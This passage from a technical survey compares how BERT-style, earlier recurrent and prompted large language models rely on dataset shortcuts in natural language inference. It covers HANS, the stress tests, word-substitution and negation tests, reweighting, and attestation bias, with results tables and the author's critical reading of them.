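| Always the most common label | 35.4 |
| BERT | 35.5 |
| XLNet | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa | 35.2 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 37.4 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 45.2 |

The transformers gained nothing from the hypothesis, while the stacked BiLSTM, which has several recurrent layers, gained almost ten points. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that the transformers have learned to relate the two sentences. This is probably true, but the test is weak evidence that they ignore the cues. None of these models had seen an empty premise in training, and a transformer that gave nearly every such pair the same answer would also score close to the rate of the most common label. It could still use "nobody" as a clue when the premise is present. The plain BiLSTM also gained only two points, so the contrast between generations depends on one older model.

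A better test changes the premise but not the hypothesis. Román Jaimes took 468 SNLI validation pairs whose hypotheses contain one of the ten word pairs most typical of a label, and had a language model edit each premise so that the label changed. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the edit moved the boys' trampoline indoors. Any cue in the hypothesis therefore points to the right label for one version and the wrong label for the other.

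The score is consistency, the share of cases in which the model labels both versions correctly. A model that ignores the premise gives both versions the same label and scores 0%. ELECTRA-Small scored 63.5% before any debiasing, so it used the premise in most cases, even when the dataset's strongest cues were present. If its 89.4% accuracy applied equally to both versions and its errors were independent, it would score about 80% (0.894²). Its lower actual score is consistent with some reliance on the cues, though some of the edited premises may be harder to interpret. Román Jaimes did not test any earlier models.

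### Two generations on the same kinds of test

Several other tests have results for both BERT-style and earlier models. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pairs, then on the special test, with the drop in points in brackets. The earlier model is a plain BiLSTM or ESIM, depending on the test.

| Test | Earlier model | BERT | Is BERT's drop smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | ESIM: 74.1 → 59.3 (14.8) | Base: 84.4 → 76.5 (7.9) | Yes |
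| "And true is true" added to the hypothesis | BiLSTM: 70.2 → 57.0 (13.2) | Large: 86.0 → 61.2 (24.8) | No |
| "And false is not true" added to the hypothesis | BiLSTM: 70.2 → 51.4 (18.8) | Large: 86.0 → 57.3 (28.7) | No |
| "And true is true" added five times to the premise | BiLSTM: 70.2 → 49.7 (20.5) | Large: 86.0 → 83.7 (2.3) | Yes |
| One word replaced by its opposite | BiLSTM: 70.2 → 13.2 (57.0) | Large: 86.0 → 64.6 (21.4) | Yes |
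| One word replaced by a related word | ESIM: 87.9 → 65.6 (22.3) | 90.8 → about 93 (none) | Yes |
| One word replaced in a negated sentence | ESIM: 87.9 → 39.4 (48.5) | Base: 90.8 → 2.2 (88.6) | No |

BERT scores higher in every row but the last. Its score drops less in four rows and more in three, so the answer depends on what each test measures.

### Pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong

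The classifier that selected the hard pairs scores 0% on them by construction. Giveaway words are misleading in these pairs. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves a set where "no" occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. A model that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction will get those pairs wrong.

All three models lost a good deal of accuracy on the hard pairs. DIIN is a 2018 model that compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other.

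| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, hard | SNLI, easy | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, hard | MNLI matched, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |

The drop on MNLI's hard pairs was already shrinking before BERT, from 16.2 points for Decomposable Attention to 14.8 for ESIM and 12.9 for DIIN. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, who used BERT-base as the baseline for their debiasing method, found that it scored 76.5% on hard pairs, a drop of about 8 points. The comparison with earlier models is approximate because the two research groups may have used different parts of MNLI's test material.

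BERT's advantage looks smaller when measured by error rates. ESIM gets 25.9% of all matched pairs wrong and 40.7% of the hard ones, a ratio of 1.57. BERT gets 15.6% and 23.5% wrong, a ratio of 1.51. The ratios for Decomposable Attention and DIIN are 1.58 and 1.56. Each model's error rate is thus higher by roughly half on the hard pairs, and BERT's smaller drop in accuracy could come mostly from making fewer errors of every kind.

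### Distractor phrases

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from the mistakes of a strong recurrent model. Of 100 wrong answers, they traced 29 to word overlap and 13 to negation words. They then built tests by adding phrases that are always true to MNLI pairs. Joining such a phrase to either sentence leaves its truth unchanged, so the correct label should stay the same:

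(premise and TRUE) entails hypothesis, exactly when premise entails hypothesis

The sentences sound odd, but people can still label them. In a sample with "and true is true" added to the hypothesis, three annotators' judgments agreed with the original label 91% of the time.

The version with "and false is not true" is supposed to measure whether models rely on negation as a cue. If models used "not" as a sign of contradiction, they should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues found that none of their state-of-the-art models did this. Instead, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often. Naik and colleagues suggest that the extra words matter more than the negation, because the added words reduce the overlap between the sentences.

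Aspillaga and colleagues later found much the same in BERT, whose errors on this test were mostly entailments that it labelled neutral. RoBERTa instead tended to label neutral pairs as entailments. False "contradiction" labels were not the main error for either model.

The two added phrases have a similar length and form, so the difference between a model's scores with each helps to isolate the effect of the negation. BERT scored 61.2% with "and true is true" and 57.3% with "and false is not true", a difference of 3.9 points. The difference was 5.3 points for RoBERTa and 11.0 for XLNet. For the six earlier models that Naik and colleagues tested, it ranged from 3.2 to 9.9. On this measure, neither generation is clearly less sensitive to added negation.

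Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than recurrent networks. When a phrase is added to the hypothesis, however, their figures support this conclusion only in the comparison with the stacked BiLSTM. On the negation test, BERT lost 28.7 points, the stacked BiLSTM lost 34.7, and the other five earlier models lost between 18.8 and 23.5.

This is partly because BERT started with higher accuracy. On the negation test, BERT kept about 46% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 33.3%, and the plain BiLSTM kept about 49%. BERT's higher score on this test therefore reflects its higher starting accuracy.

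Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, found a similar result when they averaged over all the stress-test categories in their experiment. ESIM dropped 8.4 points, from 76.8% on MNLI to 68.4% on the stress tests; BERT-base dropped 9.9 points, from 84.2% to 74.3%; and BERT-large dropped 8.6 points, from 85.8% to 77.2%.

BERT has a clear advantage when the distractor is in the premise. Adding "and true is true" five times lowers BERT's score by 2.3 points, compared with 10 to 26 points for the earlier models. But this test leaves the cues in the hypothesis unchanged, so it mainly measures how well a model handles a long, repetitive premise.

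Another result suggests that the odd phrase itself causes much of the drop in accuracy. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis up to five times. XLNet's accuracy fell about 20 points with the first repetition, then rose with each further one until it was almost back to normal. Every repetition lowers the overlap further, so a model that relied on overlap should have become steadily less accurate.

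Training the older models on one distracting phrase didn't teach them to ignore similar ones. When Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to a copy of every training pair, the plain BiLSTM rose from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test. It scored 49.0% when the test used "green is not red" instead.

### Replacing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by changing a single word or short phrase in the premise. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same event. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. People find these pairs easier than SNLI's, with an estimated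 accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

A model that relies on giveaway words gets little help from these hypotheses, because most of each sentence comes from a caption rather than from a worker asked to write a contradiction. Word overlap is also misleading, since nearly all the words match. Labeling the pairs correctly requires knowledge of word meanings, such as that a saxophone isn't a guitar.

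Earlier models often lacked that knowledge. Decomposable Attention fell from 84.7% on SNLI to 51.9%, and ESIM from 87.9% to 65.6%. InferSent also scored 65.6% in a test reported in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018). ESIM did well mainly on word pairs it had met before:

| Times the two words occur in SNLI training contradictions | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 |
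| 1 to 4 | 70.6 |
| 5 to 9 | 91.4 |
| 100 or more | 98.5 |

Pre-trained word vectors didn't fill the gap. They place words that occur in similar contexts close together, even when the words exclude each other, as "Mexico" and "Peru" do. Decomposable Attention, which doesn't adjust its vectors during training, got 46% of contradictions right when the two words had moderately similar vectors and 20% when the vectors were almost identical.

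Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) make the fairest comparison for BERT in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, where they trained all their models on SNLI. KIM is a version of ESIM that also receives word relations from WordNet, a hand-made database of word meanings. GPT is a transformer that OpenAI pre-trained to predict the next word.

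| Model trained on SNLI | Contradictions labelled correctly | Entailments labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 46.6 | 99.4 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 48.8 | 98.2 |
| GPT | 72.6 | 84.9 |
| DenseNet with dynamic attention | 73.2 | 90.8 |
| KIM | 79.0 | 97.3 |
| BERT | 93.0 | 98.0 |

When each label is weighted by its number of pairs, BERT's accuracy is about 93%, slightly above the 90.8% that BERT-base reaches on SNLI in another experiment. Because BERT's accuracy doesn't drop here, its advantage goes beyond higher accuracy on SNLI. ESIM's accuracy is about 53%, well below the 65.6% that Glockner and colleagues reported, which again shows how much separate training runs can differ. BERT leads by more than 25 points with either figure.

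Chien and Kalita measured 92.2% for BERT-base and 94.2% for BERT-large. They trained BERT on MNLI but took their ESIM score from a model trained on SNLI, so part of the gap between BERT and ESIM may come from the training data. Glockner and colleagues raised ESIM's score from 65.6% to 74.9% just by adding MNLI to its training data. The small difference between BERT-base and BERT-large is more reliable. On HANS, by contrast, BERT-large does much better than BERT-base.

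In Li and colleagues' table, ELMo's pre-trained recurrent network barely helped ESIM, which used it only as a source of extra word features. BERT fine-tunes its whole pre-trained network, so we can't tell whether ELMo helped so little because it is recurrent or because it wasn't fine-tuned. DenseNet with dynamic attention did as well as GPT on contradictions, even though it has no large-scale pre-training of the whole network.

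In a smaller test, Li and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis in 32 pairs where the entailment holds in only one direction. For example, a dog is an animal, but an animal need not be a dog. Swapping leaves the shared words unchanged, so a model that relies on word overlap will tend to give the same answer. BERT's accuracy on "entailment" fell by 97 points, as it should, while ESIM's fell by 25. Each pair is worth about three points, so the difference is far too large to come from one or two pairs.

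Naik and colleagues' antonym test gives a similar result. The plain BiLSTM labelled 13.2% of the pairs as contradictions, BERT 64.6%, RoBERTa 63.9% and XLNet 74.7%. On average, 86% of the earlier models' errors were false entailments, which Naik and colleagues attribute to the high word overlap. The correct label is always contradiction in this test, so a bias towards that label would also raise the score.

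KIM, a pre-BERT model given information about word meanings, gets most of these pairs right, so the lack of that information accounts for much of ESIM's failure. This suggests that BERT does so well because it learned much of the same information from its pre-training text. A model relies on overlap when it hasn't learned the words' meanings well enough to do better.

### Replacing one word in a negated sentence

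Negation reverses the direction of such inferences. "The girl has a dog" entails "The girl has an animal", but "The girl doesn't have an animal" entails "The girl doesn't have a dog". *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) tested SNLI-trained models on both kinds of inference.

| Model | SNLI | Without negation | With negation |
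|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

BERT scores higher than ESIM on examples without negation but far lower on those with it. The labels are balanced, so BERT's 2.2% can't come from guessing. It must make the same mistake almost every time, probably by treating the sentences as if the "not" weren't there. ESIM also scores well below 50% with negation, so its higher score there doesn't mean it handles negation correctly. It may apply the rule about specific and general words less consistently.

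This is the opposite of the familiar negation cue. BERT seems to have learned a rule about word meanings that is sound except in negated sentences, and training on SNLI did little to teach it that exception.

BERT lost less accuracy on SNLI than ESIM did when it learned the exception. After further training on negated examples, BERT scored 90.0% on held-out negated examples and still scored 90.5% on SNLI. ESIM scored 96.2% on the negated examples, but its accuracy on SNLI fell to 56.9%.

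### Weakening thousands of cues at once

Most of these tests concern one cue or one kind of change, but an ordinary sentence contains many words, each with its own weak link to a label. Serrano and colleagues tried to weaken all of these links together by giving some training pairs more weight than others. For each word and each label, they aimed for

(weight of pairs with the word and the label) / (weight of all pairs with the word) = 1/3

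For SNLI, Serrano and colleagues included 3,866 words, nearly all of those that occur in at least 100 pairs. To balance "nobody" alone, the 13 pairs with that word that aren't contradictions would need two thirds of the weight, so each would count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. Because every pair contains several words, the weights have to be a compromise between them. The average distance of a label's share from one third fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI. In MNLI, where it was only 0.022, the method raised it to 0.084, so they trained no models on a rebalanced MNLI.

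To test the trained models, they took the 50 or so words most typical of each label and split the test pairs containing them into those with the word's usual label and those with a different one. A model that doesn't use these words as cues should be about equally accurate on both groups, if the groups are otherwise equally difficult. A permutation test gives the probability of an accuracy gap in favor of the usual labels at least as large as the one observed, if the model's errors were spread at random.

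| Model trained on SNLI | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, three runs | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Recurrent network without pre-training | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

Both models were still clearly more accurate on the usual labels after rebalancing. The probabilities are much smaller for the recurrent network, but they measure the strength of the evidence for a bias, not its size. The test can also detect a bias more easily in a model that makes more errors, so the smaller probabilities don't establish that RoBERTa relies less on the cues.

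The hint of a difference is stronger in QNLI, a related task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With the original data, RoBERTa's three runs had probabilities between 0.006 and 0.053, which is weak evidence of bias, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for the recurrent network. After rebalancing, the recurrent network still showed evidence of bias, but RoBERTa did not. QNLI's cues are weaker than SNLI's, so pre-trained models may ignore weak cues while still picking up strong ones.

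Serrano and colleagues offer several reasons why the bias survived. Giving the unusual examples extra weight doesn't make them more varied, so a model still sees fewer ways in which "nobody" can occur in an entailment. Some of the unusual examples may also be of poor quality. For instance, a photo caption seldom reveals whether something is a person's favorite, so an SNLI pair that contains "favorite" and isn't neutral may be questionable.

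The weights also made other cues stronger. For 200 randomly chosen two-word sequences in SNLI, the average distance from a balanced label distribution rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A model could therefore still learn a word's old association with a label from phrases that contain the word. Pre-training can't be the only source of the remaining bias, because the recurrent network was trained only on the rebalanced data.

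## Do large generative models take the same shortcuts?

The BERT-style models covered so far learned NLI by fine-tuning on labelled pairs, and they seem to have picked up the overlap heuristic in the process. Large generative models such as GPT-4, which learn to predict the next word of a text, can instead do the task from a prompt, without any change to their weights. The prompt contains an instruction and the sentence pair to judge. Zero-shot prompting includes no solved examples, while in-context learning includes a few.

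A prompted model therefore need not have learned MNLI's cues, although it may have encountered them, because MNLI and SNLI have been public for years. It also has biases from its pre-training text. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes models' bias towards statements they learned as facts to pre-training, and hypothesis-only cues to the labelled dataset.

### A few training examples bring the heuristic back

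Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, compared RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning on NLI examples. They gave the model sentences with a gap, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned", and read the label from the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the gap. They fine-tuned it on up to 512 MNLI pairs per label, five times with different samples, and took the median result.

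| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no NLI training | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| Prompt, fine-tuned on 512 pairs per label | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| New output layer, fine-tuned on the same pairs | 81.4 | 52.6 |
| Prompt, fine-tuned with a penalty for changing the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on MNLI by 33 points but lowered it on HANS by 8. Accuracy fell below 10% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and reached 100% on the entailed ones. Before fine-tuning, the model was less biased but also poor at NLI, classifying barely half of the MNLI pairs correctly.

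RoBERTa-large reaches 77% to 82% on HANS after training on all of MNLI, so its accuracy must first fall and then recover as the training data grows. This fits the idea that models learn from rare counterexamples. A sample of 1,536 pairs would contain about three with full overlap, at the rate Tu and colleagues counted in MNLI.

The penalty in the last row of the table keeps each weight θᵢ close to its pre-trained value θᵢ*:

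loss = α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here α and λ set the strength of the penalty. The penalty recovered most of the loss on HANS. In contrast, Bhargava and colleagues had found that freezing weights made models trained on all of MNLI less robust. The two results are compatible if models learn little beyond the heuristic from a small sample, but the full dataset has enough counterexamples for larger weight changes to help.

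### Prompting and fine-tuning at the same size

Some researchers concluded from results like these that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning, but they often compared models of very different sizes, such as GPT-3 and RoBERTa-large, which has about one five-hundredth as many parameters. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on the same models. They used seven versions of OPT, a family of generative models trained on the same text, and gave each one 16 NLI examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They repeated this with ten sets of examples and tested the models on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

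The table gives the average accuracy of fine-tuning minus that of in-context learning, in points. RTE is an older and smaller NLI dataset.

| OPT parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

At equal model size, fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting. The zeros in the first row mean only that both methods failed. The last row shows a tie for the 30-billion-parameter model, although Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does better. Their conclusion fits better with the results where they chose the fine-tuned models by HANS accuracy, an advantage that isn't available when the heuristic is unknown.

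More fine-tuning data helped the larger OPT models on HANS but did little for the smallest. This probably explains why RoBERTa-large got worse in the experiment by Utama and colleagues. Fine-tuning on a few examples harms mainly smaller models.

### GPT-4 and other chat models on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested chat models on 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS. They used zero-shot prompts, prompts with three MNLI examples, and prompts with instructions to reason step by step. The last two columns below are plain averages of their figures.

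| Model and prompt | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All entailed | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 100 | 74 | 80 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 99 | 71 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 100 | 61 | 94 | 96 | 91 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 84 | 58 | 40 | 65 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 39 | 23 | 9 | 94 | 59 |
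| LLaMA2-70B, zero-shot | 41 | 54 | 35 | 69 | 56 |
| LLaMA2-70B, three examples | 4 | 3 | 2 | 100 | 51 |
| LLaMA3-70B, zero-shot | 97 | 40 | 11 | 93 | 71 |
| LLaMA3-70B, step by step | 99 | 58 | 72 | 74 | 75 |

GPT-4 got about 85% of the non-entailments right without examples, compared with 12% for BERT in the original test. Its remaining errors are concentrated on subsequences and constituents, where fine-tuned encoders also struggle.

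After being given three MNLI examples, LLaMA2-70B behaved almost exactly like ESIM. Three examples can hardly teach a statistical pattern, so more likely they pushed the model towards the answer "entailment" or brought out an association it already had. The choice of examples also matters. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples from the challenge sets instead, its HANS average rose to 72%. That is nine points better than zero-shot prompting on HANS, with the same accuracy on the non-entailments and higher accuracy on the entailments, although they describe it as worse.

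They also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The LLaMA2 results with three examples clearly fit this, as average accuracy on the non-entailments fell from 56% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 24% for the 13-billion one and 3% for the 70-billion one. Without examples, the largest model did best, with averages of 37%, 16% and 43% in the same order. The larger LLaMA3 model got fewer non-entailments right than the 8-billion one but more entailments, and both averaged about 71% on HANS.

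So scale still helps within the OPT family and, if GPT-4 is larger than GPT-3.5, between those two models, but it doesn't help in every comparison. When prompted, LLaMA2-70B scores more than 20 points lower on HANS than RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on all of MNLI, despite having almost 200 times as many parameters. The newer LLaMA3-8B also beats LLaMA2-70B by 15 points, which suggests that training matters at least as much as size.

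### Reasoning before answering

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts. They cite LLaMA2-13B, whose accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 0.8% to 41.7%. But its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so its accuracy across both kinds fell slightly. The model no longer answered "entailment" almost every time, but it had not learned to tell the pairs apart. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4 made fewer errors on constituent pairs and more on subsequence pairs, and its average accuracy barely changed.

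A model's written reasoning can contain the heuristic itself. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the premise is that a judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor. In its analysis, the model infers that the judge knew the lawyer, then answers "entailment".

Honda and Oka (2025) tried a different form of reasoning in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*. They gave models eight solved examples without explanations, with an explanation of the correct label, or with an explanation for every possible label. In the last case, the model also had to argue for each label before choosing one. They averaged the results over four samples of up to 500 test pairs.

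| GPT-4o | SNLI | HANS | Stress tests | ANLI, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 91.0 | 88.1 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| Correct label explained | 90.0 | 86.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Every label explained | 90.3 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 77.4 |

The stress tests come from Naik and colleagues, and ANLI is a dataset of deliberately difficult pairs. The solved examples came from ANLI's training data for the ANLI test and from SNLI for the other three tests. Explanations helped on the stress tests and ANLI but made no clear difference on HANS, where scores vary by one to three points between samples. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 86.9% on HANS with solved examples but no explanations.

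GPT-4o scored lower with a plainer prompt. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with no examples in the prompt. The HANS score is level with that of the best fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. In the same paper, a fine-tuned BERT-base answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 87% on HANS but lowered it to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so the model rejected more entailments of every kind.

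Tests on more natural sentences are scarce. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted models tended to do better on metaphor datasets whose premises and hypotheses had more similar wording. This is a correlation across datasets that also differ in sentence length, so it can't establish that the models use overlap as a cue.

### Have the models seen HANS?

HANS has been public since 2019, so it may be in the training data of recent models. It could not have been in BERT's, because Google released BERT in 2018. Exposure to HANS would therefore favour only the newer models.

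Even a little exposure to HANS might raise a model's score, since even ESIM reached almost 100% after training on other pairs from the same thirty templates. There appears to be no published study of how much of HANS has leaked into the training data of large models. GPT-4's uneven scores suggest that it had not simply memorised the labels, since it missed a quarter or more of the non-entailed subsequence pairs, but they don't rule out partial exposure. A better check would be to write new templates for the same three heuristics and compare a model's accuracy on the old and new pairs.

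There also appears to be no published HANS score for the strongest models of 2026, including those trained to reason at length. Their performance can't be reliably inferred from the results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a near-perfect score today would be hard to interpret without a new version of the test.

### Negation and other single-word cues

GPT-4's advantage on HANS did not extend to added negations. Yuan and colleagues attached phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, much as Naik and colleagues had done. GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell 31 points, from 85.6% to 54.3%. BERT-large had dropped 29 points on a similar test, from almost the same starting accuracy.

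GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on these pairs, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that it uses negation as a cue. BERT had mostly answered "neutral". GPT-4 still scored 71.2% when the hypothesis ended with a phrase without negation, such as "and true is true", repeated five times. That is higher than its score on the negation test with any of the four types of prompt, so the negation probably causes some of the drop in its score.

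However, part of the drop may come from a flaw in the test. Its six phrases include "and history never change" and "and nothing comes from nothing", neither of which is true by definition. A careful reader could reasonably label an entailment neutral when its hypothesis ends with such a claim.

The NLI examples that generative models write also contain strong cues to the label. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), BERT classifiers given only the hypothesis correctly labelled 86% to 96% of such pairs, while hypothesis-only classifiers in 2018 reached 67% to 69% on SNLI. The generative models evidently follow strong patterns when they write each kind of hypothesis, but this doesn't show that they rely on those patterns when they classify a pair.

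### Judging whether the hypothesis is true

A prompted model can also take a shortcut that needs no labelled data: it can answer "entailment" because it already believes the hypothesis. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, each with four solved examples in the prompt, in the following way:

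1. They asked each model whether a hypothesis, such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas", was true, false or unknown.
2. They replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail the hypothesis.
3. They compared how often the model still answered "entailment" for hypotheses it had called true and for the others.

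With random premises, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it considered true and 18.8% of the rest, a ratio of 2.2. The ratios for LLaMA and PaLM were 1.9 and 2.0. About a tenth of the random premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, so some of these answers were right, but far too few to explain a rate of 41%. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

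LLaMA and PaLM were only pre-trained, so the bias can't come from later training on instructions or human feedback. Names seem to trigger it. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names of people and places in both sentences with other well-known names, which doesn't change the correct label, the share of entailments GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rare names, it fell to 66.5%.

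To measure how much this hurt performance, they divided the original pairs by whether a model's true-or-false judgment of the hypothesis would give the right label. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Model | Belief points to the right label | Belief points to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 |

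The pairs in the last column may also be harder for other reasons, but replacing names with labels such as "location X" narrowed the gap for all three models. The effect also depends on the dataset, as PaLM lost less than four points on RTE. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in a smaller test, where its advantage over guessing fell from 14.8 points to 5.6.

With the names hidden, a bias based on word frequency became stronger. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. This shortcut works fairly often because rare words tend to be more specific, and specific statements often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". Crowd workers put a similar pattern into SNLI by replacing specific words with general ones, but these models could learn it from ordinary text.

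HANS can't detect attestation bias because its sentences are about unnamed doctors and actors, and a model can't have memorized whether "the doctor paid the actor". A model could score 100% on HANS and still accept a familiar claim that the premise doesn't support. ESIM's pre-trained word vectors can't store many such claims, but BERT could have learned them from its pre-training text, which included Wikipedia. McKenna and colleagues tested neither ESIM nor BERT, so it is unknown whether BERT already had this weakness or whether it appeared only in much larger models.
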